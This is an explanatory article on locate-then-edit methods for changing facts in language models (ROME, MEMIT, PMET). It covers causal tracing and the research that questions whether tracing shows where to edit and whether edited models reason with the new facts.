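# Locate-then-edit model editing and its critiques

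## How facts are located and rewritten in a language model

Locate-then-edit model editing is a family of methods for changing individual facts in a trained language model. These methods identify the components that recall a fact, then change the weights there so that the model, for example, places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle but otherwise behaves as before. The best-known examples, both from 2022, are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes one fact at a time, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which writes thousands at once. Much of the later literature criticizes these methods or tries to fix them. Researchers have disputed whether locating a fact helps identify which weights to edit, whether an edited model can reason with its new fact, and how many edits can be made before the model stops working properly.

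Models need correcting because training text contains errors and facts change. Retraining a large model to fix a few facts costs too much, and fine-tuning (further training on the corrections alone) tends to erode unrelated knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers also release large models as static artifacts, as Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, and changing one after release usually requires full retraining. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the intended use by writing the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. ROME had a more scientific purpose. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) offered it as a way to test a claim about where a model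 stores facts, and said it was not a practical method for large-scale training.

### Inside a transformer layer

Work on editing splits a fact into a subject ("Space Needle"), a relation ("is in the city of") and an object ("Seattle"). A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token, the token's hidden state. Every layer adds two things to that vector. One is the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other is the output of an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. With h for the hidden state, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, layer l computes

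h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The hidden state is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final hidden state, so information retrieved while processing "Space Needle" can affect the prediction only if attention moves it to that last token.

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading this structure as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. On their account, each neuron has a key in the first matrix and a value in the second. The key responds to certain patterns in the text, and the layer adds the value to its output in proportion to that response. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human annotators found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as text about television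 shows.

ROME and its successors treat the whole second matrix, W, as the store, rather than individual neurons. The key k is the entire vector that enters W and represents the subject, and the value v is the vector that comes out and carries what the model recalls about that subject. A matrix stores a set of these pairs to the extent that Wk ≈ v for each pair. This model of associative memory dates from the 1970s and is attractive because linear algebra gives an exact method for adding a pair.

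### Causal tracing

Editing such a store requires choosing which of the model's MLP layers to write to. Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to make this choice. They ran it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

Each trace takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every internal state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. The noise obscures which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but resets one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run, then lets the rest of the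 computation proceed. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the state's tracing effect (originally called the "indirect effect"). It is judged against the total effect, which is the drop in probability from the clean run to the corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, which they report as an average total effect of 18.6%. Restoring states near the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered the answer, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed there. They also discovered an earlier site at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the total effect.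 At that site, MLP outputs accounted for as much as 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6.

The last two figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing. The comparison therefore points to a group of MLP layers but cannot identify one of them. A further experiment supports the role of the group as a whole. When the experimenters restored an early hidden state but froze the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted condition, restoring the state no longer brought back the answer. Freezing attention in the same way did not have this effect.

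The averages also hide exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name, and for some facts the model predicted with low confidence, no site stood out.

Several versions of the test show a peak at the early site, but its height depends partly on the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the subject of the prompt with a comparable one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, so the model still received ordinary text. On 145 pairs of prompts, the clear MLP peak of GPT-2 XL around layer 16 almost vanished, and across window sizes the noise method gave peaks two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that heavy noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use. They do not call the original result an illusion, and on some arithmetic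 tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. Meng and colleagues had tested other kinds of noise and found the same general pattern when the noise was strong enough. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this dependence on strong noise as a weakness, because at slightly lower noise the model can recover the answer by itself.

### The storage hypothesis

From the traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, take in a vector that identifies the subject and output vectors that carry remembered properties of it. These outputs, they proposed, add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also made a conjecture that went beyond the traces. Because earlier work had found that exchanging transformer layers has little effect on behaviour, they conjectured that the arrangement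 of the middle layers plays no special role, so any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

Later work has tested the hypothesis on newer models, with mixed results. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle MLP site in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found a weaker, more spread-out version of it in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The site therefore does not depend on left-to-right training. However, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, reported that in Qwen-based models, including a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP layers.

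Part of this disagreement is about how to interpret one test. Choe and colleagues found high tracing effects for early attention, but freezing that attention in its corrupted state barely reduced them. They concluded that freezing doesn't suppress attention properly, and when they instead zeroed its output over five layers at a time, they saw a loss. Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-J in the MEMIT study, but inferred that attention merely assembles the subject's name and does not recall facts about the subject. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributes in Qwen, but only secondarily. They used a larger Qwen model than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones that Choe and colleagues feature, so size may explain some of the difference. The MLP account holds up well for the GPT and Llama families but is at best incomplete for Qwen.

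### Writing one fact with ROME

If an MLP matrix stores facts as key–value pairs, inserting a new pair directly should change what the model recalls. ROME inserts a pair at a single layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) in three steps.

To get the key k*, the method feeds the model several short random texts that each end in the subject, then averages the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. The random texts make the key work across contexts.

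The method keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the value v*, a vector that makes the model predict the new object when substituted for the MLP layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that changing the tower's location to Paris does not also change how the model identifies it.

The last step rewrites W so that it maps k* to v* while disturbing older pairs as little as possible. Let K hold the old keys as columns and V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. Assume that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means

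WC = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*. The standard method for a constrained minimum (a Lagrange multiplier, here the vector Λ) gives

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the earlier equation leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into Ŵk* = v* fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between what the matrix should return and what it returns now. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) its name. The keys stored during training are unknown, so ROME estimates C, up to a constant factor that cancels out, from 100,000 key vectors collected as the model processes Wikipedia text.

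A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, C = diag(4, 1), k* = (1, 1) and v* = (3, 1). The matrix C records that old keys point along (1, 0) more than along (0, 1). The current output for k* is (1, 1), so the gap is (2, 0). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), its product with k* is 1.25, and Λ = (2, 0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0). The new matrix is

Ŵ = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]]

and it sends (1, 1) to (3, 1) as required. An old key along the common direction (1, 0) now gives an output that is off by 0.4, while a key along the rare direction (0, 1) is off by 1.6. The update pushes the damage to where old keys seldom point. Had it ignored C, both directions would have moved by 1, and the total squared disturbance, weighted by C, would have been 5 instead of 3.2. The protection is statistical, though. No individual fact enters the calculation, and one whose key happens to lie in a rare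 direction bears the larger shift.

An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" have different subjects and therefore different keys, so changing both takes two edits.

### Measuring an edit

Researchers commonly evaluate edits with three measures. Efficacy measures whether the model now gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, generalization whether it also does so for paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity whether facts about other subjects stay the same. Mazzia and colleagues note that other papers call these measures reliability, generality and locality.

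Most of the test questions come from two datasets. The older, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), comes from question answering, and its edits insert true facts. The usual test uses 10,000 records, each with a statement, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact, and counts an answer as right only if it is the model's top prediction. Meng and colleagues found the unrelated facts too remote from the edited ones to reveal subtle damage, so they built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records that insert falsehoods to which the model initially assigns low probability. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other organizations headquartered in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, because an imprecise edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

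CounterFact scores edits leniently, counting an edit as effective when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. By this standard, ROME's single edits to GPT-2 XL reached 100.0% efficacy, 96.4% generalization and 75.4% specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning matched ROME's efficacy, but specificity fell to 40.4%.

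### Thousands of facts: MEMIT and PMET

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues found that on GPT-J it performed well for up to ten successive edits but deteriorated from 32 onwards. To edit many facts at once, they developed MEMIT, which computes one update for a whole batch of facts and spreads it across several layers.

For the batch, MEMIT gives up ROME's demand that the new pair fit exactly. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. Let K now hold the new keys as columns, and let R hold the gaps between the desired values and the present outputs. Setting the derivative of the error to zero, and again using the assumption that the old matrix fitted the old pairs best, gives

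Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ represents the old keys, estimated from sample text as in ROME and multiplied by a weight λ. A large λ protects old knowledge but makes the model learn new facts less fully; the MEMIT team used 15,000 for GPT-J. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and a single edit, the formula changes W in the same direction as ROME but by a smaller amount, so the output for k* becomes about (2.11, 1) instead of (3, 1). This smaller change probably explains why ROME generalizes slightly better when there are few edits. Later methods such as AlphaEdit constrain the update further to protect existing knowledge.

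MEMIT spreads the edit across the range of layers where freezing the MLPs made the largest difference to the traces, which is layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It searches for a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new object, and measures how far the current state is from it. It then applies an update to layer 3 meant to close a sixth of that distance. Because a change in one layer alters the inputs of all later ones, the method runs the model again before updating layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining distance. It continues this way through layer 8, where the update is meant to close all of the distance that is left. Each layer contributes about equally, so no single matrix has to change much.

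After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an efficacy of 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one edit at a time. The unedited model scored 26.4%, so ROME made it worse at the edited facts. ROME also reduced specificity from 27.0% to 0.9%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PMET*, criticized how MEMIT computes its target. MEMIT optimizes a hidden state that sums the MLP output, the attention output and everything from earlier layers, but it then edits only MLP weights to produce the whole change. (They make the same criticism of ROME, but ROME's search replaces only the MLP output.) PMET adds separate adjustable offsets to the attention and MLP outputs, optimizes them together, and keeps only the MLP offset as the target value. It includes the attention offset because a search over the MLP output alone sometimes got stuck. It discards that offset afterwards because Li and colleagues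 believe attention holds general patterns for extracting knowledge and few facts. PMET also divides the remaining distance to the target by the square root of the number of layers left, where MEMIT divides by the number itself, so the first of six layers takes on about 41% of the distance instead of 17%.

The table gives the results of 10,000 edits to GPT-J, in percent, as Meng and colleagues and Li and colleagues report them.

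| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalization | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
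| PMET | 96.9 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |

PMET's advantage is small, and its ablations suggest that much of it comes from using a square root to spread the change across layers. With MEMIT's even spread, PMET's generalization on CounterFact fell from 92.8% to 78.4%, well below MEMIT's, while specificity rose to 77.3%. Removing the attention offset lowered generalization by 3.8 points. The cleaner target value may help, but the square-root spread seems to matter more, and it raises generalization but lowers specificity.

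### From a trace to an edit layer

All these methods take their edit layers from tracing, and researchers still repeat the procedure for each new model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) selects layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B. *Moir* (2026) reports that the tracing peak is at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, and that in Qwen3 it is at layer 8 before instruction tuning and layer 14 after. Even for one fact in one model, the layer can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts that all lead from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" trace to layers 12, 16 and 20. Three prompts are a small sample, but the variation is consistent with the limited resolution that tracing's ten-layer windows already implied.

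A trace identifies the states that carry a fact during recall, because restoring them after the subject has been damaged brings the answer back. However, a trace acts on activations, while an edit acts on weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a module can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, even if its own weights do not encode the ability in question. Their experiments concern instruction following rather than facts, but the same reasoning applies. In addition, if ROME's conjecture that any middle layer can hold any fact is right, a successful edit at layer 18 does not show that the fact was there before. The best place to intervene is therefore a separate question, which Hase and colleagues tested directly in 2023. Park and Jo found that the best edit layers in their diffusion models only partly overlapped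 with the traced site, and they chose each model's layers by measuring the edits directly.

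## Tests of whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared editing success at each layer with tracing effects, both averaged over many facts. Such averages can agree even when tracing doesn't predict editing success for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared them fact by fact. They found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit at that layer will work.

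### The comparison fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, because a fact the model doesn't know has no location to find. They ran ROME on each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, including the first and the last, and measured success with a rewrite score:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false object, so a score of 1 means the edit raised this probability to its maximum. They also traced each fact, restoring five MLP layers at a time. For each layer, they kept the largest effect at any token, expressed as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed.

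If an edit works by overwriting a fact where it is stored, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%, even though many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects well away from that layer, some in layers 16 to 20.

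A regression over all facts and layers gave the same result. The table shows the percentage of the variance in ROME's results that each predictor explains, for the rewrite score and three other measures. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite score's formula to reworded prompts, the neighborhood score measures whether similar subjects keep their old answers, and the overall score is the average of the other three.

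| Measure of success | Edit layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighborhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

The first row is the best-known result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The drop there probably accounts for most of the variance that the edit layer explains, and within any other layer there was little variation left for tracing to predict. Taken alone, the row could mean only that ROME can force a new answer by editing almost any layer.

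The paraphrase score is a better test because the edit layer leaves about 72% of its variance unexplained. Tracing explains only 2.4 percentage points of that. Even this need not mean that edits work better where tracing effects are stronger, since the regression fits a separate slope for each layer and some slopes may be negative. For the overall score, Hase and colleagues found a somewhat negative relationship at most layers. When they fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the edit layer explained less of the variance in the rewrite score (75.6%), and tracing added 0.2 points. ROME's near-perfect scores therefore don't fully explain the lack of a link.

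Hase and colleagues also checked whether facts are spread over so many layers that an edit to any layer would change part of them. They repeated the regression on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, and tracing again added only 0.2 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for ten-layer tracing windows and for a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

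A remaining weakness is that the regressions account for the edit layer but not for the individual fact. Some facts may be harder to edit at every layer, which adds variance that no measure of location could explain. *KnowledgeDebugger* also found that the traced layer for a single fact shifts with the wording of the prompt. Such noise would weaken the correlation even if where a fact is stored did matter for editing. Tracing would still be a poor practical guide, because a developer choosing a layer for one fact would have to rely on the same noisy measurement.

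### Four other editing tasks

Inserting a falsehood differs from tracing in several ways, any of which might have hidden a link between tracing results and where edits work. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks, each more similar to tracing. In their example, the model completes the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain", and the ordinary edit changes the answer to "Sweden".

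- Tracing Reversal trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Forcing also raises the probability of "Spain", but on a prompt whose subject is obscured by the same noise that tracing uses.

Hase et al. ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with fine-tuning on one layer and on five. In every task except Fact Forcing, adding the tracing effect to the regression raised the explained variance in the rewrite score by at most about 1.5 percentage points. This is especially surprising for Fact Erasure, since a fact's location should matter most when the aim is to remove it.

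In Fact Forcing, tracing added 2.7 points for one-layer fine-tuning and 3.2 points for five-layer fine-tuning, raising the latter's total from 63.4% to 66.6%, but it added less than one point for ROME and MEMIT. The choice of layer still mattered far more than the tracing effect. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input, because changing the target, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, had made no difference in the other tasks. That makes sense, because tracing measures how well a layer can restore an answer after noise has damaged the subject, and Fact Forcing is the only one of these tasks that requires this repair. However, Fact Forcing has little practical use.

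### Storage and overriding

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing identifies where hidden states carry a fact during recall, which is a different question from where editing the weights best changes the answer. They still consider tracing informative about recall, and credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject. ROME works better on average there than at other tokens, although nobody had tested that link fact by fact.

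They suggest that edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little because an edit can override information from other layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer could outweigh what several others contribute. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to ROME's any-layer conjecture, and ROME's high scores across the network fit both. If the conjecture is right, though, tracing a fact to one layer gives no reason to edit that layer instead of a neighbouring one.

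The evidence for the conjecture is incomplete. Paraphrase scores depend noticeably on which layer is edited, so layers are not fully interchangeable, even if editing nearly any of them can produce the new answer on the original prompt. Hase and colleagues also dispute the premise that exchanging layers does little harm. They cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, which would make the any-layer idea surprising if true.

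### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They started with an existing method that trains a simple classifier on each head's output, picks the 16 heads that best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to those heads as the model generates text. Editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16.

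Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with a trained edit. They used pairs of true and false answers to train a rank-one weight change, restricted to a given set of heads, that made the model favour the true answers. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as training the heads in every layer, but it often worked just as well at the same random heads as before. Its success at the chosen heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located there. They next tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five were as effective, though the classifiers had rated none of those five highly. The chosen heads' original advantage seems to have come largely from how the fixed vector was computed, since both the vector and the choice of heads relied on the same activations.

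These experiments concern a broad behaviour and attention heads, so they don't show that facts lack a location in MLP layers. But the problem they expose also applies to ROME, which searches for its new value by gradient descent too. At many layers, that search may be able to find a vector that makes the model output "Paris", whatever the layer stored before. Evidence for the storage hypothesis therefore has to come from the tracing and freezing experiments, not from ROME's success.

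*LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localization methods with each other measures only whether they agree, because no independent record exists of where a model stores a fact. It introduces a testbed that fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so that researchers can test methods against a known answer. The testbed is meant for unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, and knowledge planted this way may not resemble what a model learns in ordinary training.

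### One fixed layer for every fact

If tracing cannot pick a layer for each fact, developers could look for a single layer that works well for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the one "golden" layer that had the best average. In six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the two did not differ significantly in rewrite accuracy, their main measure of efficacy. Most of the other gaps were small. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, for example, rewrite accuracy was 1.000 with the best layer for each fact and 0.987 with the golden layer.

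This partly fills the gap in the regressions of Hase and colleagues. The score from each fact's best layer is an upper bound for any method that chooses a layer for each fact, and the bound is generous because the best layer is chosen after seeing the results. If using the same layer for every fact scores within a point or two of that bound, even a perfect way of locating individual facts could hardly improve efficacy.

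The largest differences were on WikiBio, a dataset with long queries. For GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each fact gave 0.890, the golden layer 0.826 and the layer chosen by tracing 0.689. The last comparison flatters the golden layer, which Datta and colleagues had selected on the same test data. They also offer a practical method that uses only a separate sample of edits. For each layer it computes

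Σ g(old answer) · g(new answer)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that layer's weights and the sum runs over the sample. The layer with the highest total becomes the edit layer. On WikiBio its choice scored 0.748, which is better than tracing but closes less than half of the gap to the golden layer. Specificity fell slightly, from 0.569 to 0.559. Averaged over datasets and editing methods, the gain over tracing in Datta and colleagues' combined score was only about 2%.

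Tracing beat random layer selection in these tests. It seems to find a reasonable region of the network but not the best layer within it. The golden layers differed between models but stayed much the same across datasets, so a developer could measure them once for each model.

### Layer averages and single facts

Some later studies report that tracing effects match where edits work. Park and Jo applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at successive positions in two diffusion language models and compared its efficacy with the tracing effect at each position. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working over a much wider range. Two other localization methods closely matched tracing in both models, so the low correlation in Dream is not specific to tracing.

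These correlations measure something different from the −0.13 of Hase and colleagues, so the results don't conflict. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only each layer's average scores. Suppose layer 5 has high average scores for both tracing and editing, and layer 25 has low averages for both. Across these two layers, the averages correlate perfectly, even if a fact with a strong trace at layer 5 is no easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one. The overlapping windows also smooth both curves, which tends to push such correlations towards −1 or 1.

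The difference between averages and single facts explains only part of the disagreement. Dream's 0.33 is also a correlation of averages, and Datta and colleagues, who used only averages, found better layers to edit than those identified by tracing. Average editing success matches the average tracing effect when both fall off in the same layers, as in LLaDA, but not when edits succeed in almost every layer. Tracing also doesn't always find the best token. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, Park and Jo found the strongest tracing effect at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

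The claim that tracing guides layer choice in audio models has weaker support. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced spoken prompts through Qwen2-Audio and edited the three layers with the highest tracing effects. They did this separately for the first and last words of the subject, and for the audio encoder and the language model behind it. They conclude that tracing offers "actionable guidance", but they tested no layers with low tracing effects, so the experiment cannot show that layers with high effects are better to edit. The ranking within the top three was also unreliable, since the highest-ranked layer gave the best edits in two of the four cases and the worst in the other two. Their evidence that tracing shows which word to edit is stronger. The first word of the subject had the larger tracing effect, and audio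 edits on it scored higher at all three layers.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing at layers selected by tracing with editing at the last three layers, and found a modest benefit from tracing. In Gemma3, edits at the traced layers had an efficacy of 95.2%, compared with 94.8% for the last three. The gap was wider on a fine-grained test of generalization, at 75.0% to 70.9%. The study used a trained network to produce its edits, so the figures may not carry over to ROME or MEMIT.

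### Locating the lookup instead of the output

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept the criticism of tracing but reject the broader conclusion that localization doesn't help. They argue that methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the final output. This favours components that extract and format the answer, and editing those may leave the underlying knowledge intact. They looked instead for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's representation, a stage they call fact lookup.

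For a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained classifiers to predict the right sport from the hidden states after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they took the MLPs in those ranges as the lookup stage. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so they first identified the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most to the result through those components. They edited by fine-tuning only the selected parts of the model, with the same number of trainable parameters for the lookup, tracing and random selections.

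All the selections did about equally well on the prompts used for training, but they differed when Guo and colleagues asked for the same facts as multiple-choice questions. After they changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new answer more than 40% more often than models edited anywhere else. They also retrained each edited model on the original answers for half of the athletes and checked whether the original answers for the other half came back. Up to 63% of the old answers returned after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

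Their unlearning experiment included training the whole model as a control. After being trained to forget which athletes play basketball, models still gave the right sport on 84.9% of multiple-choice questions when the training targeted traced components, 19.6% when it targeted the whole model, and 11.0% when it targeted the lookup layers. Most of the improvement over tracing therefore needed no localization, though targeting the lookup layers helped further.

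The other results are mixed. Unlocalized and randomly placed edits came close to the lookup edits in the retraining test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the old answers returned under any selection, so that test could not distinguish them, although the lookup edits held up better on multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues also chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts and judged it by robustness, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts success for each fact, so the two results are compatible. The lookup layers also lie early in the network, roughly where ROME and MEMIT already edit GPT-J. Since Guo and colleagues changed weights only by fine-tuning, their experiments don't show whether ROME or MEMIT would benefit from the same analysis.

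## Tests of whether an edited model uses the new fact

The standard measures do not test an edit's ripple effects, which are the changes to other facts that should follow logically from it. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France instead of the United States, but its height should stay the same.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from the Wikidata knowledge base. It has 2,000 edits based on recently added facts, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the questions about it follow six criteria.

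- Logical generalization: Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should now include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
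- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues scored a model only on edits that had worked, and only on questions it could answer correctly before the edit. Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every case, but logical generalization was much less reliable. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more connected facts to update. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later method aimed at logical generalization, treats it as the hardest criterion.

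Relation specificity was also low, at 37.6% for ROME in GPT-2 XL. The usual specificity test misses this damage because its prompts are about other subjects. The damage likely occurs because ROME's key represents the subject, so a prompt about Prince's mother can retrieve the value written for his sibling.

As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". With random facts in LLaMA-7B, this averaged 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. The model could draw most of the inferences when the fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability cannot account for most of ROME's failures.

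### Questions that chain facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer inferences in *MQuAKE*. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each of their questions chains two to four facts, at least one of them edited. They kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall individually. They wrote three versions of each question and counted a success if the model answered any of them correctly.

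Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the chained questions correctly. After editing, it gave the new answer to 7.4% with ROME, 7.0% with MEMIT and 1.5% with fine-tuning. The individual edits had mostly worked, since after MEMIT the model could recall every separate fact in 91.3% of the chains. Prompting the edited models to write out their reasoning raised the score to 19.9% with ROME and 11.8% with MEMIT, far below the unedited model's 39.5% under the same prompting. On a second dataset, built from real changes such as new heads of government, ROME and MEMIT made every edit successfully, but the edited models answered 0.3% of the chained questions.

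Zhong and colleagues also proposed an alternative, MeLLo, which stores edits as text outside the model. It has the model split a question into steps and check each answer against the most relevant stored edit. GPT-J with MeLLo scored 38.9% when only one question's edits were applied at a time. When the edits for all 3,000 questions were applied together, it scored 14.2%, compared with 5.4% for MEMIT.

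### The deeper-layer explanation and repair

A model can recall an edited fact but fail to use it in a chain of reasoning. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) traced this problem to where the model looks up the fact. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, and the prompt is "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The prompt doesn't contain the word "Spain", so the early layers have no subject token at which to match the edited key. The model has to work out "Spain" first and then retrieve its capital.

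Zhang and colleagues studied how unedited GPT-J answers prompts that require two facts but don't name the subject of the second. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into word probabilities as if it were the final one. At the last token of these prompts, the signal for the unstated subject peaked in layers 15–17 and the signal for the answer in layers 21–24. Suppressing the subject's signal in the hidden state around layers 17–19 lowered the final probability of the answer. They concluded that the model retrieves the second fact from deeper MLP layers, which an edit to layers 3–8 leaves unchanged.

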